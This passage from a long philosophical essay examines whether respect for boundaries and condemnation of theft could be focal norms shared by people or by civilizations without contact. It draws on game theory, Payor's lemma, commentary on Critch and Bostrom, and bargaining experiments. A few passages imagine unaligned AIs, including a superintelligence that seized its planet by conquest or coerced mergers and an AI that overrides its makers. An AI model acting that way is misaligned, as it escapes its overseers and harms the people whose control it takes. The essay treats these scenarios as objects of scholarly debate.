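Rules about fences may nevertheless spread more easily than rules that need wider support, because Ann and Ben can respect a fence whatever everyone else does. Friedman suggests that conventions often begin with pairs or small groups of people who benefit at once, and others then imitate them. Two whaling captains could both gain from a rule about who owned a whale that one ship had harpooned and another had brought in. A limit on the total catch would have helped only if nearly every captain observed it, and the whalers had no such limit. Hume similarly argued that two neighbours could agree to drain a meadow but a thousand people could not.

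### Other lines that stand out

Suppose Ann and Ben both want an orchard that lies between their farms. They could draw the line at the stream on one side, at the old wall on the other, which marked the boundary in their grandparents' time, or so that each gets half the trees. All three options are conspicuous. Ben has more children to feed, so he might think need is the obvious test. Any of these could become the focal point if both neighbours expected to use it.

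Equal shares are a serious rival to boundaries even in evolutionary models. In *Fair Territory*, Carmichael and MacLeod (1998) studied a population in which agents with better strategies for bargaining and trading come to dominate, and found that the successful agents are loss-averse. A norm of equity is stable and efficient when bargainers have the same information, but private property may emerge when information about what each person has is private. On this account, the boundary between Ann's and Ben's land might matter more when they can't observe what the other has.

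Which option becomes a focal point depends heavily on who is looking for one, as an example from Friedman shows. Two people see the numbers 2, 5, 9, 25, 69, 73, 82, 96, 100, 126 and 150, and win a prize if they choose the same one. He expects mathematicians to choose 2, the only even prime, and most other people to choose 100. The players succeed because they notice only a few of the ways a number can be special. If they could think of something special about every number, none would stand out, so greater intelligence does not necessarily make agents better at finding a common focal point.

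A player can also try to change what the other notices. In Friedman's example of two people dividing a dollar, a 50–50 split is obvious if they are thinking about money. If both believe that an extra dollar means less to someone with a higher income, they may instead try to divide the benefit equally, which gives the richer person more of the money. The richer person therefore has a reason to bring up this belief before they start bargaining. Ann and Ben could do the same in their talks, with Ann pointing to the stream and Ben to the number of people he has to feed.

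Possession can be ambiguous too. Hume tells of two Greek colonies that each sent a messenger to claim a deserted city. The messengers raced for it, and the slower one threw his spear into the gates before the other arrived. The colonies disagreed about which had taken possession. Schlicht (1995), whose account of property builds on Hume's, argues that the tendencies that help people form stable property rights also produce conflicting convictions about those rights.

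In the Hawk–Dove game with values of 4 and 6, two animals that both think they are the owner will fight and average −1 each. When this happens in one contest out of five, the average payoff in a Bourgeois population falls from 2 to 1.4. When it happens in half of them, the average is 0.5, which is less than the 0.67 that animals get when they ignore ownership. Friedman similarly expects violence between people to be especially likely where cultures meet, because the two sides may not recognise the same boundaries.

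Some boundaries depend less than others on a shared way of seeing things, because two strangers could discover the reasons for them without having a custom in common. Friedman observes that a person can move their own body by an act of will, while anyone else has to use force or threats to move it. He therefore calls the body a person's "natural property", and extends the idea to a gun that only its owner can find and, to some extent, to land that its occupant knows well enough to defend. Letting people control their own bodies is also easier to enforce than letting them control each other's.

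Under this argument, Ann has a much stronger claim to her body than to the orchard, which Ben could pick as easily as she could. The argument also depends on what others can do. If Ben found an easy and reliable way to control Ann, her body would no longer be natural property in Friedman's sense, although its outline would be as visible as before.

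## The claim that civilizations without contact would share the norm

Two civilizations so far apart that no signal could ever pass between them cannot watch each other, learn from past quarrels or fear retaliation, as Ann and Ben can. If each respects boundaries because it expects the other to, both must have reached that expectation by reasoning alone.

### Coordinating without a signal

The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter called one way of doing this superrationality. Oesterheld (2017), in *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making*, explains it with a game adapted from Hofstadter's. Twenty people receive the same letter and must answer C or D without communicating. Answering C gives each of the other nineteen $2, and answering D gives the person who answers $5. Each person gets $38 if everybody answers C and $5 if everybody answers D, but whatever the others do,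 a person gets $5 more by answering D.

According to the letter, the organiser also chose people who think alike about problems of this kind. If the other nineteen were exact copies of you, they would answer as you did, so you would get $38 by answering C and $5 otherwise. A weaker resemblance can also favour C. Suppose your answering C should raise your estimate of each other person's chance of answering C by *p*. Answering C is then better if 38*p* is more than 5, so *p* must exceed about 13 percentage points. With 2,001 people, the threshold falls to an eighth of a percentage point. Oesterheld applies the idea to a universe or multiverse with a vast number of agents, some of whom think as we do.

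Your answer doesn't cause anyone else's, so people who count only the causal effects of a choice will still answer D. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) describes another route to cooperation, in which programs read each other's source code before they play and use proofs to decide what to do. Two such programs can cooperate even if their code differs, and neither ever cooperates with an opponent that defects. But civilizations without contact can't read each other's code, so they would have to work out what kinds of minds probably exist elsewhere and how those minds would reason.

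### Norms instead of trades

In *Acausal normalcy* (2023), Critch argues that civilizations without contact could share norms. He starts from a more familiar idea, acausal trade, in which two civilizations each simulate the other to find out what it would do. For example, one cares about animals and the other about beautiful paperclips. The first makes some paperclips, expecting the second to give some animals happy lives in return.

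Critch thinks simulating each other is an inefficient way for civilizations to reach an agreement, because each simulation has to contain the other civilization's simulation, which contains another, and so on. A written argument or a formal proof can refer to itself without going on forever, so it needs much less computation. A commenter doubted that this made simulations worthless, since a civilization could use both methods and could fill in the results of the inner simulations instead of running them.

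Dealing with one partner at a time is also inefficient. If there are very many civilizations, it makes more sense to ask what most of them would value, because many could then reward the same act. They could also agree on what nobody should do and refuse to trade with those who did it. Critch thinks people have long attempted something like this in moral philosophy.

He considers rules about respecting boundaries likely candidates for norms that civilizations would share without contact. "You should get my consent before entering my home" strikes many people as more important than a rule about copying each season's fashions, and he attributes the difference to the boundary. He applies the same rule to aliens, who should get our consent before visiting Earth, and to civilizations with no causal link to us, which should get it before filling our surroundings with copies of themselves or with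 their ideas.

Civilizations without contact can't physically cross each other's boundaries, so Critch presumably means that last rule to cover cases where local people act on a distant civilization's behalf. For instance, humans might reason about what a distant civilization wants and then build an AI that pursues it here.

Critch chose this norm because he thinks moral beings need boundaries to exist and function, and because he expects that respecting them would be easy to agree on. In the comments he adds that because a membrane or a fence really exists, someone considering a norm about it can easily imagine many others considering the same norm. He leaves the full argument for later, and in 2026 he published a longer argument about theft.

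The first reason explains why every being would want others to respect its boundary, but not why it would respect theirs. A parasite needs its own membrane, yet it lives by getting through its host's. One commenter thought Critch had not justified the passage on boundaries and should remove it. Another found it simpler to talk about preferences. People mind someone entering their home uninvited far more than they mind someone's unfashionable coat, so a rule that gave weight to strong preferences would protect homes without mentioning boundaries.

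### Payor's lemma

Beings who want their own boundaries respected might agree to respect each other's, but this seems to start a regress. Ann will stay on her side if she expects Ben to stay on his. Whether Ben does depends on what he expects of her, which depends on what he thinks she expects of him. Critch uses a result by James Payor, set out in *Modal Fixpoint Cooperation without Löb's Theorem*, to stop the regress.

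Let *x* be the statement "everyone in the group cooperates". Write □*x* for "the group can prove *x*", and put ⊢ in front of anything that is provable. The statement □*x* → *x* then means that if the group proves it will cooperate, it really will. *Payor's Lemma in Natural Language* calls a group like this trustworthy. The lemma is:

If ⊢ □(□*x* → *x*) → *x*, then ⊢ *x*.

If we can prove that the group will cooperate once it has verified that it is trustworthy, then we can prove that it will cooperate.

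The proof needs two rules besides ordinary logic, and Kumar's *Self-Referential Probabilistic Logic Admits the Payor's Lemma* sets out both. Necessitation lets us go from a proof of *x* to a proof that *x* is provable. Distributivity lets us go from a proof that *x* → *y* is provable to a proof that if *x* is provable, so is *y*.

| Line | Where it comes from | In words |
|---|---|---|
| 1. ⊢ *x* → (□*x* → *x*) | Ordinary logic: if *x* is true, anything implies it | If the group cooperates, it is trustworthy. |
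| 2. ⊢ □*x* → □(□*x* → *x*) | Line 1, by necessitation and distributivity | If the group verifiably cooperates, it is verifiably trustworthy. |
| 3. ⊢ □(□*x* → *x*) → *x* | The assumption | If the group is verifiably trustworthy, it cooperates. |
| 4. ⊢ □*x* → *x* | Lines 2 and 3 together | The group is trustworthy. |
| 5. ⊢ □(□*x* → *x*) | Line 4, by necessitation | The group is verifiably trustworthy. |
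| 6. ⊢ *x* | Lines 3 and 5 together | The group cooperates. |

Each member checks whether the group is trustworthy and joins in if it is. These checks are enough to make everyone cooperate, so Ann doesn't have to work out what Ben thinks she thinks. Earlier proofs of this kind relied on Löb's theorem, which states that if □*x* → *x* is provable, so is *x*. A proof that includes proving Löb's theorem takes about 18 lines, compared with six here.

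None of the six lines depends on what *x* is about. It could be "Ann and Ben both stay on their own sides of the fence", "Ann hands over a tenth of her harvest and Ben leaves her the rest", or "Ann and Ben fight every October". If they would act on verified trustworthiness about the fighting, they will fight. *Comparing Payor & Löb* notes that Critch's strategy needs a definition of "cooperation" in advance. A commenter there added that when *x* is bad, being ready to do it merely because you believe it will happen is harmful fatalism. The lemma therefore leaves the choice of norm as open as the folk theorems did.

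Line 3 also assumes a great deal. Ann and Ben could make it true by adopting the right policies where each could check the other's. A civilization can't check whether anyone beyond its reach has adopted such a policy, and can at best assign some probability to it. *Comparing Payor & Löb* says that cooperation based on Löb's theorem holds up badly under uncertainty and that Payor's lemma is more promising. Kumar offered a probabilistic version of the lemma, but later added a note calling the essay's framing "somewhat confused", while standing by some of its core intuitions.

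### Merging utility functions

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has written a good deal about decision theory, asked Critch why we should expect norms at all. Each civilization might instead work out its ultimate values, express them as a utility function, and merge that function with the others' so that they all pursue one combined goal.

Critch replied that committing to a merger makes you vulnerable, so you first need rules about whether to merge, how, and how much. One question is whether to add the utility functions or multiply them. Another is what to do about a "utility monster", a party that has exaggerated its preferences to get more out of the merger.

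Suppose Ann and Ben have 100 units of some resource. Ann gets 1 unit of utility from each, and Ben has changed himself so that he gets 3. If Ann receives *x*, the sum of their utilities is

*x* + 3(100 − *x*),

which is largest when Ben gets everything. The product is

*x* × 3(100 − *x*),

which is largest when each gets 50. Replacing the 3 with 300 would not change that, so Ben gains nothing by exaggerating. Critch cites Scott Garrabrant, who has written about this contrast and observed that adding is more like having no boundary between the parties, while multiplying is more like having one.

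Counting Ben's utility for a third as much as Ann's removes his advantage under the sum, but every division of the 100 then gives the same total, and the parties still have to agree on the weights. Maximizing the product requires a starting point rather than weights. The example measures both utilities from zero, whereas Nash's rule measures them from what each party would have without a deal. Critch seems right that the parties must settle something before they can merge. They could use a boundary such as a fence to settle it, but they could also start from whatever each would hold after a fight.

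Critch adds that a combined goal must survive attempts to overthrow it, since some civilizations might merge to oppose it. He regards this too as a question about boundaries, but the word now covers any decision about who joins with whom. Ann and Ben could follow every rule about consent when they merge, and their combined goal might then require them to pull down the fence. Critch's reply therefore gives a reason to expect rules about joining, but that is not enough to expect rules that protect homes and planets.

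### Who the other participants would be

Dai's second objection was that most participants might be unaligned AIs, meaning AI systems whose goals differ from those their makers intended. He thinks humanity is at high risk of creating one, and sees no reason to think we are unusual among civilizations at our stage. Critch replied only to the question about merging.

An AI with strange goals would still have hardware and territory to protect, so it might favour respect for boundaries. It would have less reason to care about Critch's "moral beings", and it might have come to power by overriding its makers' boundaries. Bostrom (2024), in *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host*, points to another difference. Humans would much rather have one galaxy for certain than a 1% chance of a hundred. An AI that valued every galaxy equally would be indifferent, and so more willing than we are to gamble on taking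 somebody else's galaxies.

Another commenter expected natural selection to shape the membership, because civilizations that expand aggressively would end up with most of the resources and the others would drop out or lose to them. *What can we say about the cosmic host* describes an argument by Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg that a civilization might expand despite a consensus against it, because splinter groups could launch their own missions once the cost fell far enough. It also reports the opposing view of Jacob Haqq-Misra and Seth Baum that limits on energy and materials, and the difficulty of coordinating across light-years, would restrain growth.

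Expanding into empty space crosses nobody's boundary, so selection for expansion doesn't have to favour civilizations that invade their neighbours. It favours them if invaders gain more than they lose, and Maynard Smith and Parker's condition for fighting over a territory would also apply. Even peaceful expansion could leave latecomers with nothing, and they would then have little to lose by attacking, like Grafen's desperate animals.

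Critch's own selection argument is that most species that exist want to go on existing, so he expects them to reject any norm against their own existence. But an expansionist civilization could reject such norms and still take its neighbour's planets.

### Cooperation without a rule about boundaries

Writers on superrationality now use the name "evidential cooperation in large worlds" for applying it to distant agents. In one of Oesterheld's examples, someone who cares only about reducing suffering lives in a world where little suffering remains. She could reduce it a bit further, which would be worth 1 to her, or create a happy and inventive society, which would be worth 100 to agents elsewhere who value such things. Far away, someone who values only art and interesting events lives in a world full of suffering that she could easily relieve. If the two reason alike, each does better when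 they help each other's causes.

Oesterheld concludes that all the cooperators should maximize the same impartially weighted sum of their utility functions. This is close to Dai's merger, and it gives boundaries no special status. Boundaries matter only as much as the cooperators care about them, and under this rule the cooperators should cross one if doing so would raise the sum. Oesterheld's practical advice includes promoting cooperation on Earth and moral pluralism, which might often mean leaving people alone.

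*Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (2023) treats choosing a compromise as a bargaining problem with a disagreement point, and argues that the Nash solution could be a focal point. At first sight, distance gives civilizations the fallback that Ann needs a fence to secure. If they reach no compromise, each can still pursue its own values in its own region without being invaded by the others.

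But a civilization that cares about events far away is still open to threats, much as Bob could upset Steve without leaving his own house. A distant civilization could fill its own region with whatever the first most hates. One commenter on Critch's essay mentioned the work of fiction *Project Lawful*, which argues that agents would probably coordinate to avoid creating what is worst by one another's values. This norm rivals Critch's, since it would forbid things a civilization could do entirely within its own borders.

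Bostrom uses "cosmic host" to mean whatever beings' preferences and agreements prevail on the largest scale. They might be advanced civilizations, superintelligent AIs, the operators of a simulation we live in, or gods. They could come to share norms because advanced societies develop similar values, or because each bases its choices on a model of how the others choose. He argues that we would have moral and prudential reasons to respect these norms and to build AI that respects them.

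He doesn't name respect for boundaries as one of them. He comes closest when he compares us to guests who should follow the rules of the house, and when he suggests that a good cosmic citizen may have a "purview" in which to pursue its own preferences. The host's norms would set the limits of that purview, and he concedes that those norms might give powerful civilizations more votes.

Other parts of Bostrom's account fit poorly with minding one's own business. The host may care about what happens in regions it doesn't control, and it may want us to build superintelligence partly because that would increase its influence here. But Bostrom thinks a host might sometimes hold back. He imagines parents who could inject their child with a serum that would make the child choose to take over the family farm, but refuse out of respect for the child's autonomy.

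*What can we say about the cosmic host* expresses doubt that radically different civilizations would reason similarly enough for their choices to be strongly correlated. It still proposes a minimal set of norms for those that might cooperate: keeping beliefs accurate, giving weight to everyone who matters morally, putting the prevention of extreme suffering first, cooperating with agents whose choices are linked to one's own, and avoiding irreversible steps. None of these norms concerns boundaries. The essay also describes John Smart's hypothesis that advanced civilizations avoid sending messages to others because doing so would make them all more alike. Such a rule is stricter than Critch's, because asking for consent requires sending a message.

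These writers were not trying to match one another's answers, so their disagreement doesn't fairly test whether a norm is a focal point. But they are all human, and several have read each other's work. If they arrive at different norms, it is hard to be confident that beings with different bodies and histories, and no contact with each other, would all arrive at Critch's.

Critch expects civilizations to disagree internally about what the norms are. He points out that humans often treat each other badly, and that even a norm shared throughout the cosmos would not control behaviour the way a law of physics does. He does not offer the idea as a solution to AI safety, because he strongly suspects that AI systems would not automatically discover and obey such norms. If he is right, people who want an AI to respect their boundaries will have to build it to do so, or be able to stop it when it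 doesn't.

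## The argument that condemning theft is a universal focal answer

In *Schelling Goodness, and Shared Morality as a Goal* (2026), Critch imagines civilizations with no contact all facing the same moral question. Each can answer only "good" or "bad", and each tries to give the answer most of the others will give. Having only two options makes agreement easier, since the civilizations would be unlikely to arrive at the same norm if each could choose from every rule it could think of. If the question is about stealing, he argues, the answer most will give is "bad".

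### Schelling questions

Critch defines a Schelling version of any multiple-choice question for any population. It asks what the population's most common answer would be if its members answered separately, with little or no communication, and it were common knowledge that everyone was trying to give the most common answer. Common knowledge means that everyone knows this, knows that the others know it, and so on. For example, people asked whether Asia is big may wonder what it is being compared with, but they will feel fairly sure that yes is the answer everyone would settle on.

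In the cosmic version, the players are every plausible kind of intelligent civilization. They share no history, so they can rely only on what any successful civilization would know. The game is hypothetical, and Critch's claim is about how real beings would answer if they played it.

He also keeps the moral judgment mild. "Stealing is bad" means only that stealing counts against a plan that involves it. Two people could accept this and still disagree about whether a starving man may steal a loaf of bread.

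### Why more participants might help

Critch illustrates the game with two people who have agreed to meet in Paris the next day but haven't said where or when. If one has lost her phone and the other may not know it, she can't be sure that he is guessing too. If the whole city's network is down and both know it, both will probably go to the Eiffel Tower at noon. Critch then adds ten strangers in the same position, all trying to join the largest group. He expects this to make people more confident in choosing the tower, since it is often easier to predict what most of a large group will do than what one person will do.

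Walking across Paris takes effort, so people will stay at home if they doubt that anyone will be there. Suppose you value finding somebody at 10 and avoiding the walk at 3, so you will go if the chance of finding somebody is above 30%. You think each other person has a 10% chance of turning up. You stay at home if there is only one other person, but if there are ten, the chance that at least one turns up is 1 − 0.9<sup>10</sup>, or about 65%, so you go. The others can do the same calculation, which makes them more likely to go and gives you more reason to go too. Critch calls this feedback the Schelling participation effect.

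People answering a moral question have to decide when to stop thinking and commit to an answer. Suppose you understand how 10% of the population would respond, and nine-tenths of that group would say "bad". If this was easy to work out, others may have noticed it too and answered "bad" for that reason, so you become more confident that the remaining 90% will say the same.

Adding participants reduces only the uncertainty that comes from who happens to be in the group. If 55% of a population would say "bad", a random group of 11 will have a majority for "bad" about 63% of the time, and a group of 1,001 almost always will. With aliens, we don't know whether the figure is 55% or 45%, and adding more of them wouldn't help us find out. Critch accepts that the effect starts only if people already have some minimum confidence in an answer. For theft, that confidence has to come from an argument,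 whereas in the Paris example it comes from the tower's fame.

### The case against theft

Critch defines stealing as violating the resource boundaries of an agent, or part of a system, that is capable of mutual coordination. The violation must happen without permission and predictably upset expectations about who controls and possesses what. He came to the subject through his earlier work on boundaries, and explains in the comments that he was looking for an existing English word for taking something out of somebody else's boundary.

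Critch thinks most civilizations, weighted by population, would develop some norm against stealing, because it upsets the expectations on which plans depend. Anything with plans, resources and an internal structure depends on at least some of them staying stable. The chemical pathways in a bacterium must not interfere with each other too much, and computer programs may crash if they interfere with each other's use of memory.

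The case for "stealing is good" is much harder to make. If a civilization openly held this view, each part of it would have to devote a lot of resources to guarding its supplies from the others. Critch can think of exceptions, such as a civilization where everything is communal and nobody plans locally, but he considers them contrived. He points out that even a commune needs stable expectations about who will get to use what.

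Anyone who considers both cases can see that the first is simpler, and can expect others to see this too. People trying to match each other's answers therefore have a reason to say "bad", and this reason gets stronger as they expect more others to act on it.

Critch gives extra weight to scale-invariant norms, which help at every level of organization. A rule against theft can apply between Ann and Ben, between their village and the next one, and between planets. He argues that civilizations that follow such rules should grow larger and so make up more of the population that is answering.

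He makes a similar argument for mutually beneficial trade, and adds a list of questions whose answers he thinks readers can work out. One is whether it is good to uphold stable resource boundaries that both sides can recognise, and to prefer bargaining and consent over seizure, which he answers with "good". He says he would find it reassuring if other people and AI systems could easily derive such answers independently, though anyone who has just read his list can't provide an independent test of this.

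### What counts as theft

Critch's definition of theft excludes stable predation and parasitism because everyone involved can anticipate them. He leaves them out so that many kinds of beings could accept the norm against theft. But by this definition, Ben may not be stealing if he takes a third of Ann's harvest every October, since both of them expect it and plan around it.

The same could be true of the raid Ben would make if their talks failed. If both firmly expect the raid, Ann would still be bargaining from 10 even if every civilization in the universe condemned theft.

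Critch considers the objection that he has built the answer into the definition of theft, since almost anyone would disapprove of something that ignores permission and destabilizes expectations. He replies that the basic argument has to be nearly obvious, or other civilizations wouldn't all find it. He finds it interesting how civilizations, by reasoning about one another, can turn a simple argument into confidence about the shared answer.

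This is a fair defence of the method, but it limits how the answer can be used. The definition refers to resource boundaries without specifying where they are, so Ann and Ben can agree that stealing is bad while each accuses the other of stealing from the orchard.

### Recognizing a norm and following it

Critch distinguishes recognizing a norm, endorsing it and adhering to it. A civilization recognizes a cosmic Schelling norm if it can tell which answer would win the matching game. It endorses the norm if it tells its members or others that the norm is good, and adheres to it if it acts accordingly. A civilization might recognize a norm without endorsing or adhering to it, or it might also endorse the norm but hypocritically fail to adhere to it.

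A norm could become the shared answer even if hardly anyone follows it. Critch imagines that 1% of the population benefits slightly from following a norm that some behaviour is good, 99% has no norm about it, and almost nobody follows the opposite norm. "Good" may still be the shared answer if people can easily work out that the first norm is more useful than its opposite. In the comments, he recalls communities where people trying to match each other's survey answers would have said that premarital sex was bad, although most of them were having it.

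These distinctions protect the argument from counterexamples, but they also make it a poor guide to how people will behave. Ann's no-deal payoff is 30 if Ben stays on his side of the fence, regardless of how he would answer a survey. Critch claims only that invading is bad. He says violent invasions probably happen between civilizations, and he speculates that ours should spend something on defending itself.

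He does offer reasons to follow the norms. An agent that follows them can find more partners, avoids the continuing burden of hostile relations, and looks like a promising partner to civilizations it may meet later. These reasons all depend on the agent needing or wanting partners, so they should influence Ben more when he is Ann's equal than when he is far stronger.

One commenter thought the shared answer to "should you follow your own moral sense or the cosmic answer?" would be to follow your own moral sense. Critch replied that he was asking people only to take the cosmic answer into account. Wei Dai asked whether this meant most cosmic Schelling norms wouldn't be norms in the ordinary sense, because hardly anyone would be guided by them. Critch answered that he uses "norm" for any statement of the right type, even one that nobody follows, such as the statement that it is good to eat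 uranium with applesauce on Tuesday afternoons. But he expects nearly every cosmic Schelling norm to have at least a few followers.

Another commenter suggested that the population would approve of exploiting sentient beings who have no power. Critch doubted this, since beings who might one day lose their own power would want a norm of mercy to protect them. He was less sure of this than of the answer on theft, and not at all sure how many civilizations would show such mercy. A party that expects to stay in power has little reason to want that protection.

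### How a simple argument can mislead

Critch gives an example in which the obvious answer is wrong. Suppose 10% of the population would call something good for a simple reason, 20% would call it bad for a simple reason, and 70% would call it good for a reason that is hard to understand. In all, 80% would say "good". But someone who understands only the simple reasons would see twice as much support for "bad" as for "good", and might conclude that "bad" is the focal answer.

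He thinks the case for "good" would be strong in this example if more successful civilizations are better at understanding difficult arguments. Even so, each of the 70% would need to expect that enough of the others had found the same difficult reason. If they weren't sure, they might switch to the simple answer too.

A longer argument that humans haven't found could therefore outweigh the short case against theft. Critch acknowledges this, though he says attempts to construct such an argument usually seem to fail. He speculates that a proof might eventually cover arguments of every length, but he doesn't offer one.

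### Theft from outsiders

Many human groups have punished theft among themselves while raiding their neighbours, which seems to count against the idea that condemning theft is universal. Critch replies that such a group already recognizes that theft is bad among those it cooperates with, and merely cooperates with a narrow set of people. Critch also argues that the group could work out that cooperation among more people would need the same rule, even if it went on raiding.

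One commenter objected that the question lumps together stealing from your own group and stealing from outsiders. If asked about each separately, raiders might expect everyone to agree that stealing from your own group is bad and stealing from outsiders is good. Critch answered that theft between groups is theft at the next scale up, where the groups belong to a larger system that can also prosper through trade or collapse through conflict. He conceded that if people had to say which was better, the shared answer might be stealing from outsiders.

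*How does The Circle grow, exactly?* gives an imagined example of how the rule might spread, in which a man comes to believe that he shouldn't steal even from outsiders because trade is worth much more than stolen cattle. But a comment on it observes that empires seem to be built largely out of theft. Trade beats raiding when the victims can defend their cattle or have something to sell that a raider can't simply take. A commenter on Critch's essay added that law enforcement is harder at larger scales, so a norm that works between neighbours may be less reliable between nations.

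A commenter also asked why it would be bad to steal from a civilization with no causal connection to ours. Neither trade nor retaliation is possible in that case, so restraint lacks its usual benefits. The commenter hoped that successful civilizations would extend the norms they had learned from direct dealings to such cases, and thought this more likely if power remained widely distributed than if, for example, one company took over the world. Critch replied that he expects the distinction between causal and acausal cases to disappear once people settle on the kind of causation that matters for morality.

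### Who is answering

A commenter who had lived in Paris for most of their life thought first of the square in front of Notre-Dame, not the Eiffel Tower. An AI model they tried the puzzle on chose the tower when asked in English and the square when asked in French. This was one informal test, but it fits the choice of Grand Central by Schelling's Yale students.

The choice of population matters even more when nobody can observe that population. Critch weights civilizations by population. A commenter argued that if he was instead weighting them by the resources they command, he was giving too little weight to bacteria and to single agents that have consumed their home planet. An agent alone on its planet has no neighbours to trade with or steal from, so it may never have needed a norm against theft.

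Critch suggests a less arbitrary way to choose a mixture of possible minds. One would start with any broad mixture, ask each mind in it what mixture it would consider broad, average the answers, and repeat the process with the new mixture. He thinks it more likely than not that "stealing is bad" would win at every stage, provided that the first mixture wasn't chosen to get a particular answer.

A commenter worried that this process would favour minds that count only themselves. Suppose 99% of minds are open-minded and split their weight equally between open-minded minds and solipsists, while the other 1% are solipsists who give all their weight to solipsists. The open-minded share falls to 49.5% after one round and halves again in every later round. Critch replied that civilizations grow better when their members recognize that others exist and do useful things. That may explain why solipsists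 would start out rare, but in this example the averaging lets them take over however rare they are at first.

### Human intuitions and alien questions

Critch also considers whether he is projecting human intuitions onto imaginary aliens. To guard against this, he mainly asks what norms civilizations need to function, instead of guessing what aliens value. He also recommends looking for conclusions that conflict with our intuitions. For example, he tentatively suggests that it is probably good to acknowledge that AI systems might have experiences that matter morally, a claim he thinks many people today would reject.

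Dai doubted that this was enough. When he uses AI agents to write code, he often shuts down one that is going wrong and takes back its resources. He imagined a civilization run this way, with countless agents serving one superintelligence that had taken over its planet by conquest or by mergers agreed under threat. Such a civilization might think stealing was good because asking permission wastes resources, or the question might never come up. On this view, people condemn theft because they have different values and because someone who seizes resources can't easily create loyal agents to make full use of what was seized.

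Critch responded by asking how often Dai intervenes. If Dai interrupts an agent after more than half of the small pieces of text it produces, it seems odd to treat it as a separate agent. Another commenter pointed out that coding agents currently have no resource boundaries to violate. If these replies are right, there is no theft inside Dai's imagined civilization. But then the civilization also hasn't learned from internal experience that theft is harmful, as Critch expects civilizations to do.

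Dai also thought Critch was assuming that everyone would try to converge on the same questions. Critch replied that the shared question is part of the thought experiment, not a claim about real agents. This answers the objection to his definitions. But real civilizations without contact have nobody to give them the question, so to share a norm they would have to converge on the question as well as the answer.

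### Ethics as the policy of a coalition

davidad, who directs a programme on AI safety at the British research agency ARIA, goes further than Critch. In a 2026 dialogue between tutor vals and davidad, he makes coordination among minds without contact the basis of ethics itself. He believes that every logically consistent world exists, and that a world has more weight, or "reality-juice", if minds in other worlds choose to simulate it. Minds can therefore increase one another's weight, much as websites once climbed the search rankings by linking to each other. He claims that there is a largest coalition of such minds and that the ways of being it favours are the ethical ones.

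He infers four properties of the coalition's policy:

- It must be easy to work out, since it is a focal point.
- It must make some members better off and none worse off, because nobody can send an army to a world they can't reach.
- It must make room for diverse minds, because a coalition gains weight from the variety of its members.
- It must combine information from different worlds, because a simulation that makes no use of a world's details could leave that world out.

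Davidad considers Critch's views on this subject the closest to his own. Critch's argument doesn't require confidence that any particular civilization exists, whereas davidad's depends on a coalition that affects how much weight each world has.

davidad expects independent minds to agree on principles that value non-coercion, but respect for boundaries is not on his list. His argument rules out invasion only between worlds that can't reach each other, so it gives Ben no reason to leave Ann alone, and it doesn't address threats made from a distance. The coalition is also hard to reconcile with a rule of consent, since an alien who simulates Ann's world can't ask her first, though davidad expects strict limits on interfering with a simulation once it is running.

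One reader of the dialogue called the theory "only a promissory note" and wanted to know how robust the definition of the largest coalition is, and whether the coalition's policy is compatible with near-term human flourishing. davidad thinks it would be a mistake for recognizably human systems to keep control of most of the future.

Davidad and Critch also expect different things of AI. In *Dialogue*, a debate with Gabriel Alfour, davidad proposes that leading language models came to grasp what it means to be good somewhere between GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.5. He thinks further self-improvement would probably bring such systems closer to that ideal, though he mentions a risk of 5–8%, which he considers unacceptable. Critch suspects that AI would be easier to align with cosmic Schelling norms than with arbitrary ones, but he doesn't expect AI systems to follow them automatically.

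## Bargaining experiments on earned entitlements and disagreement payoffs

Economists can observe how people bargain, though nobody can ask a distant civilization what it would do. Since the early 1980s they have run experiments in which they fix what each person gets if talks fail and then record the deals. The experimenter guarantees these payoffs, as if Ben couldn't touch Ann's 30 and she couldn't touch his 10. The experiments therefore test whether people with a secure fallback bargain from it, as Nash's solution assumes, but not whether a boundary holds under pressure. Whether people do bargain from their fallback depends a good deal on how they got it.

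### A fallback won on a coin flip

Elizabeth Hoffman and Matthew Spitzer designed the best known of these experiments in 1982 to test the Coase theorem. One common form of the theorem states that people who can bargain freely will choose the arrangement with the largest total payoff, whoever holds the legal right to decide. McAdams (1998), a review of experiments in law and economics, describes the procedure. Two students sat in a room together, and a coin flip made one of them the "controller". The controller could choose any row of a chart without the other's agreement, and the experimenters would pay both students the amounts in that row.

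| Row | A receives | B receives | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $0 | $12 | $12 |
| 1 | $4 | $10 | $14 |
| 2 | $6 | $6 | $12 |
| 3 | $8 | $4 | $12 |
| 4 | $9 | $2 | $11 |
| 5 | $10 | $1 | $11 |
| 6 | $11 | $0 | $11 |

If B was the controller, B could choose row 0 and take $12. But row 1 had the largest total, $14, and the students could sign a form to divide it differently. B's fallback was therefore $12, A's was nothing, and the surplus was $2. An even split of the surplus gives B $13 and A $1. Hoffman and Spitzer (1985) draw this prediction from Nash in *Entitlements, Rights, and Fairness*. If A was the controller, the same reasoning gives A $12.50 and B $1.50.

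The students nearly always chose the largest total. With this chart, 23 of 24 pairs chose row 1. Bargaining seems to be the reason, because when Harrison and McKee ran a similar experiment without letting students pay each other, none of the 12 decisions produced the largest total.

Surprisingly, over half of the 114 bargains in the 1982 experiment ended within a dollar of an even split. More controllers split the money evenly than received at least what they could have taken alone. In *Preferences, Property Rights and Anonymity in Bargaining Games*, Hoffman, McCabe and colleagues (1991) single out 12 pairs in which the controller could have taken $12 alone. All 12 pairs split the $14 evenly, so each controller gave up $5 by agreeing to a deal.

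In Nash's theory, no party accepts less than its disagreement payoff. An even split of $14 would be the Nash solution if both students had disagreement payoffs of zero, so these pairs bargained as if the coin flip had never happened. Hoffman and Spitzer suspected that the students didn't think a coin flip gave anyone a right to more. Hoffman and colleagues add that people often use lotteries to be fair, such as when they hand out hunting permits or basketball seats. Students who saw the experimenter being fair to them may have felt they should be fair to each other.

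### Telling people they had earned it

In 1985 Hoffman and Spitzer varied how a student became the controller. Some pairs flipped a coin and others played Nim, a short game of strategy. In half the versions, the experimenters also told the students that the winner had "earned" the right to be controller.

When winners were not told that they had earned the role, 61% of the bargains were nearly even. The figure was 50% when the winner of a coin flip was told this, and 32% when the winner of the game was. The statement had a clearer effect than the game did. Apparently, a person in authority could make a fallback seem more rightful just by calling it earned, even if the holder had only won a coin flip.

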